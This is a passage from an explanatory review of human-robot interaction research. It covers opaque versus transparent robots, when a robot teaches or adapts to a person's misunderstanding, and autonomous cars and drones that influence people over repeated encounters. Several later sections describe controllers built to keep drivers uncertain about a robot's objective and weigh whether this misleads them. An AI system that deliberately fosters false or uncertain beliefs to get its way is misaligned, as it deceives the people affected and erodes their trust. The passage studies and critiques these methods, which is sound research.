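This happens because the human treats every move left as evidence of a confused robot. A human who knew that both types would go left would learn nothing from these moves and still give a 20% chance that the robot was capable. The human's average belief across both types has also fallen from 20% to zero, which can't happen to someone who applies Bayes' rule with a correct prior and likelihood.

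The definition of opacity covers both observers because it compares the final belief about a capable robot with the final belief about a confused one, without comparing either with the truth. "Withholding information" accurately describes what the robot does to an observer who stays at 20%, but the robot gives the observer in the example a false belief.

The capable robot isn't deceiving the human under the working definition, since it goes left to reach the block and would do so even if the human weren't learning from it. But a false belief can do harm even if the robot didn't set out to create it. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) argue that a collaborative robot should anticipate false beliefs that would harm the task. In the five-step game, the human's false belief does no harm because the team has nothing left to do once it has the block.

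### Short interactions and slow learners

The number of steps left matters even to a human who interprets the robot perfectly. If the team starts at 0.9 with five steps, moving right to test the robot is again worth 1.2. With only four steps, a team that discovers the robot is confused is at 1.0 and doesn't have enough steps left to get back to the near block. The test is then worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the human should go left without testing the robot.

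The shortage of time is worse when the human learns slowly, because the robot has to repeat the signal and the human keeps acting on the wrong belief until they understand it. If the human never learns, the signaling is wasted.

Sagheb and colleagues checked these effects in simulations of the line and of a robot arm with three blocks to choose from. They varied the length of the interaction from 5 to 15 steps and the change in belief after each observation from 0.1 to 0.9. For each combination, they calculated the share of starting states and priors for which the best robot was opaque. That share fell as interactions became longer and as people learned faster. Some opacity remained in short interactions even with an ideal Bayesian human who knew the robot's strategy, and there was more with a human who remembered only the robot's last action.

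These shares may exaggerate how often a robot has to choose between informing people and doing the task. In the simulated version of the line, the human moves only 0.1 per step, so even a capable robot and a human who both go right cover only 1.0 in five steps. They can't reach the far block from anywhere in the left half of the line, so the robot's capability makes no difference there. Such starting points can count as opaque even though the robot has nothing useful to reveal.

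### Driving a car and stacking blocks

In an online study by Sagheb and colleagues, people shared control of a simulated car with a robot. The researchers recruited 44 people and analyzed results from the 30 who passed a comprehension check and finished the survey. Each drove through three situations (passing another car, turning and parking) four times, twice with an opaque robot and twice with a transparent one. Every drive lasted three steps, and the car's movement was the sum of the person's input and the robot's.

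Teams earned more with the opaque robot (t(179) = 2.62, p < 0.05). The difference was significant for passing and turning but not for parking. People showed no clear preference between the robots (p = 0.29). Most individuals rated the two about equally, so the result did not come from two groups with strong opposite preferences canceling out.

The main test treated 180 pairs of drives as independent, but each person contributed six pairs. This can make a result look more certain than it is.

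The researchers then asked 13 people to build block towers with a physical robot arm. Each person built eight towers of six blocks, taking turns with the robot. A capable robot could use large or small blocks, while a confused one could use only small blocks. After each tower, the person said whether they thought the robot was capable or confused. They were right 75% of the time with the transparent robot and 48% with the opaque one, compared with 50% for guessing. Teams again earned more with the opaque robot (p < 0.001), and people again had no clear preference (p = 0.63).

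The 48% accuracy doesn't show that the opaque robot left people uncertain. Half of the robots were confused, so people who all wrongly concluded that every opaque robot was confused would also have been right half the time. To tell uncertainty from false certainty, the researchers would have needed to report people's answers for each type of robot, or how sure people were.

The scoring helps explain why opacity did well. The team gained 0.5 points when the person and the robot chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each large block added only 0.1. The person had to choose first. Leaving aside the blocks' colors, suppose people know the opaque robot will always use small blocks. They can match it every time, for 1.5 points over three rounds. A transparent robot uses large blocks if it can, so in the first round people have to guess, and their best guess earns 0.15 points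 on average. Even if they know the robot's type from then on, the next two rounds average 0.6 each, for a total of 1.35. The transparent robot would score higher only in towers of at least five rounds.

So people may have benefited from knowing what the opaque robot would do next rather than from not knowing what it could do. Sagheb and colleagues also suggest this. In Dragan and Srinivasa's terms, the opaque robot was more predictable.

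The comparison also favored the opaque robot because the researchers programmed it to maximize the team's reward, but gave the transparent robot an additional reward for revealing its type. If people behaved as the model assumed, the transparent robot could at best have tied. The studies therefore test whether people behave enough like the model for strategies based on it to work, and in these short tasks they seem to have done so. The studies don't show how the opaque robot would compare with one that revealed its type only when that helped the team.

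### From hidden capabilities to hidden objectives

The hidden fact in these studies was the robot's capability, so extending the result to a hidden objective is an inference. The reward in the value equation would have to depend on the hidden type, r(s, θ) instead of r(s), and the human would be uncertain about both what the robot would do and what each outcome was worth.

Whether concealment helps the team could depend on whether the human has a safe option. The near block is worth 1 to the team whether or not the robot is capable, so the human can choose it without learning the robot's type. Small blocks are a safe option in the tower for the same reason. But suppose a robot knows which of two machines a customer has ordered and its human partner doesn't. If no part is useful for both machines, the human has to find out which one was ordered before they can help.

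Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, simulated a task of this kind. A leader knew the order in which a team had to collect six items from a grid, and a follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up an item alone. They compared a leader that optimized only for the collection task with one that also moved to make the target clear. They ran 250 trials of each on seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20. Teams with the clearer leader generally did as well or better, even though its movements were less direct.

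This fits the explanation based on time and learning. The follower applied Bayes' rule to the leader's actions, the team had up to 600 steps, and a follower with the wrong target was no help. Sagheb and colleagues' model would also favor transparency under these conditions. But Faria and colleagues used a program as the follower, so their results don't show how people would cope with a hidden objective when they have only a few steps to infer it.

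The joystick experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer. Participants didn't know which goal the robot arm had inferred, and they handed over control sooner when its movements made this clear. They could use the information at once by letting go of the joystick, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' participants had to commit to a block before the robot moved. Ratings of how intuitive the arm was accounted for 86% of the variation in ratings of the collaboration. But the same people gave both ratings, so this could partly reflect how much they liked the arm overall.

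### When to teach and when to adapt

A robot that shares a person's reward may also have to decide what to do about a misunderstanding the person already has. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* examines this with a task in which a person and a robot arm clear a table. Each cup or bottle that ends up in a bin earns both of them 1 point. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock a bin of cups off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle, or that it can't lift a second bottle, which is full of water.

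| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The person begins with a mistaken version of this table and sees no reason to do anything except clear cups. The robot can adapt to the mistake by staying idle, which reliably earns 2 points per round. Or it can teach the person by trying something that will go wrong, so that they see what help it needs. In the model, each time the person sees an action, they learn its correct payoffs with probability α (alpha) and learn nothing about the other actions.

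With α = 0.9, and a robot that can tell whether the person has learned only from what they do next, the expected totals are:

| Number of rounds | Always stay idle | Always pick up the nearest bottle | Always try for both bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

If there are only one or two rounds, the robot should stay idle and leave the misunderstanding uncorrected. If there are three, it should fail at the harder action immediately, because this loses fewer points in the first round than it is expected to gain in the next two. Over three rounds, teaching is worthwhile only if the person learns fast enough, with α above about 0.63. The pattern is the same as on the line, except that here the robot informs the person by showing them a weakness.

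If a robot is going to teach, it should do so at the start. The researchers prove that when the robot can see whether the person has learned, the best policy never switches from an action the person understands to one they don't. A lesson helps in every remaining round, so any lesson worth giving late would have been worth more earlier.

An experiment tested the model with 60 people over three rounds. One robot assumed that people would learn only about the action they had seen. In the version where it couldn't directly observe whether they had learned, it tried for both bottles from the start. The other robot assumed that a single failure would teach people everything, so it began with the nearest bottle, which lost fewer points, and then tried for both. But 6 of the 10 people who saw this hadn't realized that they needed to empty the second bottle. The first robot earned 42% more on average,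 and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and told the robot whether they had learned.

People learned somewhat more slowly than the researchers expected. After the first failed attempt at both bottles, 73% responded correctly in the next round, rather than the 90% assumed in the model. Even at 73%, trying for both bottles would be worth about 6.6 points over three rounds, compared with 6 for staying idle.

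Both robots in the experiment tried to teach, so the advantage of teaching over adapting is a result from the model that the experiment didn't test directly. The robot could explain itself only by failing, and even then the experimenter had to tell people that its motors had exceeded their limits. A robot that could say beforehand that it can't lift a full bottle might avoid failing in the first round, and teaching would then be worthwhile even in a one-round task.

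## What happens over repeated encounters

Suppose a self-driving car that is trying to merge always drops back and waits for another gap if the driver in the next lane doesn't make room. A driver who has never seen the car before may slow down to let it in, but one who meets it on every commute will probably stop doing so, because what they infer from each meeting becomes their prior for the next.

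Suppose the driver starts with even odds that the car is defensive, and always drops back, or assertive, and drops back half the time. Easing off is worth 0 to the driver. Holding speed is worth 1 if the car drops back and −15 if it merges anyway. At first the driver expects the car to drop back 75% of the time, so holding speed is worth −3 on average. Each time the driver sees the car drop back, for them or for someone else, the odds that it is defensive double. After three such observations the odds are 8:1, and the driver expects the car to drop back 94% of the time. Holding speed is then worth about 0.1, slightly more than easing off, so the driver no longer has a reason to make room.

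The car behaves the same way throughout. It influenced the driver only while the driver was unsure what it would do.

### How influence fades

People learn this lesson quickly. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which a person's car and an automated one started at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. In the control group, the automated car backed off whenever the person drove onto the bridge, and one participant called it "completely submissive". Of the 18 people in this group, 16 took the bridge out of turn at least once in 20 rounds, and all 16 did it again. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was.

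Something similar happens on real roads. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo robotaxi got there before her, because she knows it will wait. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle, which the experimenters attributed to people exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. Drivers can learn this from encounters with different cars, because cars that run the same software tend to behave alike.

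Not everyone takes advantage of an AI, however. In the games Karpus and colleagues studied, Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, but people in Japan cooperated equally with both.

An assertive robot can lose its influence too. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested a car that treated each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the car) acts first and a follower gives the best response. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the person down without a collision, while participants earned points for getting ahead. Each participant had 36 encounters with the car, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

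The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and passed more often in their last encounters than in their first (p < 0.001). Another 10 people, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals, also got further by the end (p < 0.001). The one exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start. Everyone had practiced without the other car until they reached expert scores, so the change probably wasn't just an improvement in driving skill.

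These participants may not have learned anything about the car's objective. A driver who notices that the car always moves left can pass on the right without knowing why. Dragan and colleagues' deceptive robot similarly lost much of its effect after only six situations.

### Planning for a person who changes

The car in that study planned as if people would always respond to the same action in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Under its definition, a robot influences someone if the robot's behavior changes how that person acts and earns the robot more reward than it would otherwise get. The person doesn't have to hold a false belief, and may end up better or worse off.

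Their model of the human has three parts:

- The human's action depends on the physical situation and on a current strategy, such as driving defensively.
- The next strategy depends on the situation, what both sides just did, the current strategy, and a set of response rules, such as "slow down if the car merges".
- The response rules can themselves change, depending on the situation and what both sides did.

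The second part covers short-term reactions and the third covers longer-term adaptation. A driver who slows down for the first few merges may adopt a new rule, such as speeding up to block the car. Both the strategy and the rules can change within an encounter or between encounters.

The robot can observe the physical situation but not the strategy or the rules, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it from the person's actions. It chooses actions for their total reward over all the encounters, so a merge that works today may be a bad choice if it makes the driver more aggressive next week. An action can also be worth taking because the person's response reveals which rules they are following. This planning problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, which extends the one in the plate game to a state that the robot can only partly see.

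Sagheb and colleagues derive two earlier families of methods by simplifying this framework. In the game-theoretic family, the human's strategy is a correct prediction of the robot's next actions, and there are no changing rules. Nothing is hidden from the robot, so it only has to find the actions to which the human's best response suits it. In the other family, the robot learns how a person's strategy shifts from one encounter to the next, but treats the rules behind those shifts as fixed. It also plans as if it will discover everything hidden at the next step, so it never acts only to gain information.

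Both simplifications leave out the change in the rules. The trusting human in the plate game has the same limitation, because their belief about θ changes but they never suspect that the robot is holding back.

In one simulation, a driver at first responded to the car's moves but began to take the lead if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to responding. Over 100 encounters, the car that used the full framework slowed the driver more and had fewer collisions than the Stackelberg car. However, its software already listed the two roles it had to choose between, leading and responding, and real people may change in ways the designers haven't listed.

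### Keeping people uncertain

Solving the full problem takes a lot of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues also use a shortcut from the 2022 paper. The robot looks one step ahead and maximizes

task reward + λ × entropy of the human's next belief about the robot's reward

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two possibilities, it is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the person is certain. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much task reward the robot will give up to keep the person uncertain.

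In an experiment testing this, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower while a drone kept crossing their path. The ordinary Stackelberg drone gave way whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The other drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Each person met each drone 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up to let people pass (p < 0.001), though the statistical test treated more than 300 measurements from 11 people as if they were independent.

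The study doesn't establish that unpredictability prevented a decline. The ordinary drone backed up more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). People may also have given way because the unpredictable drone was sometimes more aggressive. A third drone that always waited until the person was very close would have helped separate the two explanations.

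In a later study, twenty people drove alongside three simulated cars, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The first was the Stackelberg car, the second was the same car with random noise added to its actions, and the third used a near-exact solution of the full framework. All three initially got people to slow down or yield. People learned to get around the first two, but the third still held them back at the end, and they made significantly less progress against it in both settings (p < 0.001). The third car also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, though not fewer than the noisy car on the highway.

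Participants found the third car harder to predict than the other two, including the noisy one. All three cars had the same reward function, which didn't reward unpredictability, so the third car's unpredictability came from planning for people who adapt. Random variation in a car's steering doesn't help much if its overall behavior is still easy to anticipate.

In this study, as in the 2022 driving experiment, the car scored higher when the person went slower, so its objective directly opposed the person's. A car whose only objective was to get room to merge would gain less from keeping people uncertain once they had made room.

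### The cost to trust

An unpredictable car may get its way but be unpleasant to drive beside. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that weighs these two effects against each other. The controller tracks a nearby driver's slow-changing belief b (φ in the paper), which runs from 0 if they think the car is assertive to 1 if they think it is defensive. It also tracks the driver's fast-changing strategy, which is how much weight they currently put on getting ahead and on avoiding a collision. A driver who thinks the car is defensive tends to put more weight on getting ahead.

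The software keeps 20 guesses about the driver's belief and, for each one, 50 guesses about the driver's strategy. It gives more weight to the guesses that best explain how the person drives. Because the belief affects driving only through the strategy, the software also takes into account what the driver would have inferred from the car's recent merging.

The planner then compares possible movements by their effect on the driver's belief:

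belief cost = w × influence cost + (1 − w) × trust cost

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H)² + 0.2 × b²

trust cost = 0.9 × H² + 0.1 × (1 − b)²

Here H is the entropy of the driver's belief, and w (β in the original notation) sets the balance between the two aims. With w = 1, the car tries to keep the driver uncertain, and the cost is lowest when the driver thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the car is defensive. With w = 0, the car tries to be readable, and the cost is lowest when the driver is sure that the car is defensive. Either way, the planner effectively rules out movements that are too likely to cause a collision or spoil the merge.

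A third version can switch between the two settings from one merge to the next. It becomes unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if the driver's belief that it is defensive rises above 0.7. It becomes readable again once neither condition holds.

Mun and colleagues simulated 30 drivers who each met a merging car 20 times. They measured how far each driver got, so a lower number means the driver yielded more.

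| Car | Driver's average progress |
|---|---|
| Readable and defensive | 1,958 |
| Unpredictable | 1,534 |
| Readable and assertive | 1,963 |

The switching car came between the first two. The readable, assertive car had no more influence than the readable, defensive one. Mun and colleagues conclude that predictability affects influence but the direction of the driver's belief does not.

That conclusion follows largely from the simulated driver's design. The driver turned cautious when H was above 0.75, meaning that it put the chance that the car was defensive between about 21% and 79%. It turned aggressive when H stayed below 0.70 for six steps, meaning that its estimate stayed below about 19% or above about 81%. The driver therefore became aggressive even when it was sure that the car would not give way.

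This is hard to justify when the only choices are to yield or risk a crash. In the example at the start of this section, a driver who sees the car merge ahead even once knows it is assertive. Holding speed is then worth −7 on average, so the driver should always make room. The same is true in the game of chicken, where a player who is sure the other won't give way does best to yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that a version of this game can explain how pedestrians yielded to a real automated vehicle in an experiment.

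Mun and colleagues based the simulated driver on the earlier findings that people exploit predictable robots. But in the 2022 driving experiment, people could avoid an assertive car by anticipating its path and steering around it. Predictability may matter most when people can get around the robot, while the direction of their beliefs may matter most when they can't.

Mun and colleagues then asked 30 people to drive against the readable, defensive car, the unpredictable car and the switching car, with 20 merges for each. The table gives their median ratings of the cars on a seven-point scale.

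| Rating | Readable and defensive | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The switching car slowed people significantly more than the readable car did (p < 0.01), and its effect was not detectably different from the unpredictable car's (p = 0.811). People trusted the switching car more than the unpredictable one (p = 0.0128), but their median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. They were also significantly less comfortable with the switching car than with the readable one, and found it harder to anticipate (median 4 against 6).

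Unpredictability may not fully explain the loss of trust, because the readable car was also the one that let people go first. The researchers didn't test the readable, assertive car with people, so we don't know whether people would have trusted it or yielded to it. They demonstrated the switching controller on a real vehicle, which merged ahead of a human driver over ten encounters, but they didn't run a comparison.

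### Whether keeping people uncertain is dishonest

In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence. Their example is uncertainty about whether the robot wants to avoid collisions. Peng and colleagues say critics could call such methods "strategic dishonesty".

Whether an unpredictable drone deceives people depends partly on what they are uncertain about. The drone varied how close it let people come before giving way, so someone who was unsure when it would give way had an accurate belief, like a goalkeeper facing a player who chooses at random where to shoot. But the drone's reward function always penalized collisions. Someone who came to think that it might not penalize hitting them had a less accurate belief than they would have had after watching a consistent drone. This is deception by Sobel's definition. Whether it also fits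 the working definition depends on what counts as a false belief, as it did for the strategic human in the plate game.

The goalkeeper has also agreed to play against an opponent, whereas a commuter hasn't agreed to a contest with the car in the next lane and may reasonably want to know whether it is trying to avoid them. Designers could defend some uncertainty if it made everyone safer, for example by discouraging drivers from cutting in. Their defense would be weaker if the uncertainty only helped a drone cross a room sooner. They would also need evidence that the uncertainty improves safety, and Mun and colleagues report that the earlier unpredictable methods narrowed safety margins.

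### Rules that still work when people know them

Peng and colleagues instead have the car follow a publicly committed rule for nudging forward at intersections. The car's intention can differ at each intersection, so a driver who knows the rule perfectly still doesn't know what the car will do this time. Because learning the car's intention one day doesn't reveal its intention the next, nudging can remain an informative signal. If the car nudged forward every time, drivers would learn to ignore the nudge.

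Publishing the rule answers the objection that it is hidden, but drivers might still come to trust the signal less. Under the settings in the simulation, about 47% of the nudges would come from cars that then stop, and drivers may notice this. The rule leaves no margin for a loss of trust, because it makes each nudge only just convincing enough to make the driver careful. If the trust weight fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the driver's belief that the car would go would reach only 37% after the same nudge, short of the 40% needed. The car would have to detect the decline and send fewer false signals.

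A robot can also be predictable without being easy to exploit if its response depends on how people treat it. Cooper and colleagues tested this with another 37 people in the bridge game. The car followed the right-of-way rules until the person took the bridge out of turn. In the next round, the car took the bridge and crossed slowly, delaying the person by about 18 seconds and limiting their earnings to 2 cents. It went back to following the rules once the person respected its right of way.

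Of the 31 people who took the bridge out of turn at least once, 14 never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016). One said that it "only took one time" to realize that the gain wasn't worth the delay. The car also sounded its horn when someone went out of turn and throughout the punishment round. The researchers found that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving this way. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn.

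*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a similar result. In each of ten rounds, participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then chose whether to cooperate. They cooperated as much with AI agents designed to act fairly as with other people, but less with agents designed to be cooperative or selfish. A robot that always gives way may not earn the goodwill its designers hope for.

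Punishment would be harder to use in traffic. The car would have to recognize a driver it had met before, and blocking a road to punish one driver would also delay everyone behind them. A simpler response is to make the car more assertive and let people learn this from how it drives. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Drivers who had learned that these cars always wait would then have an outdated prior, and the risk of a collision would be highest until they updated it.
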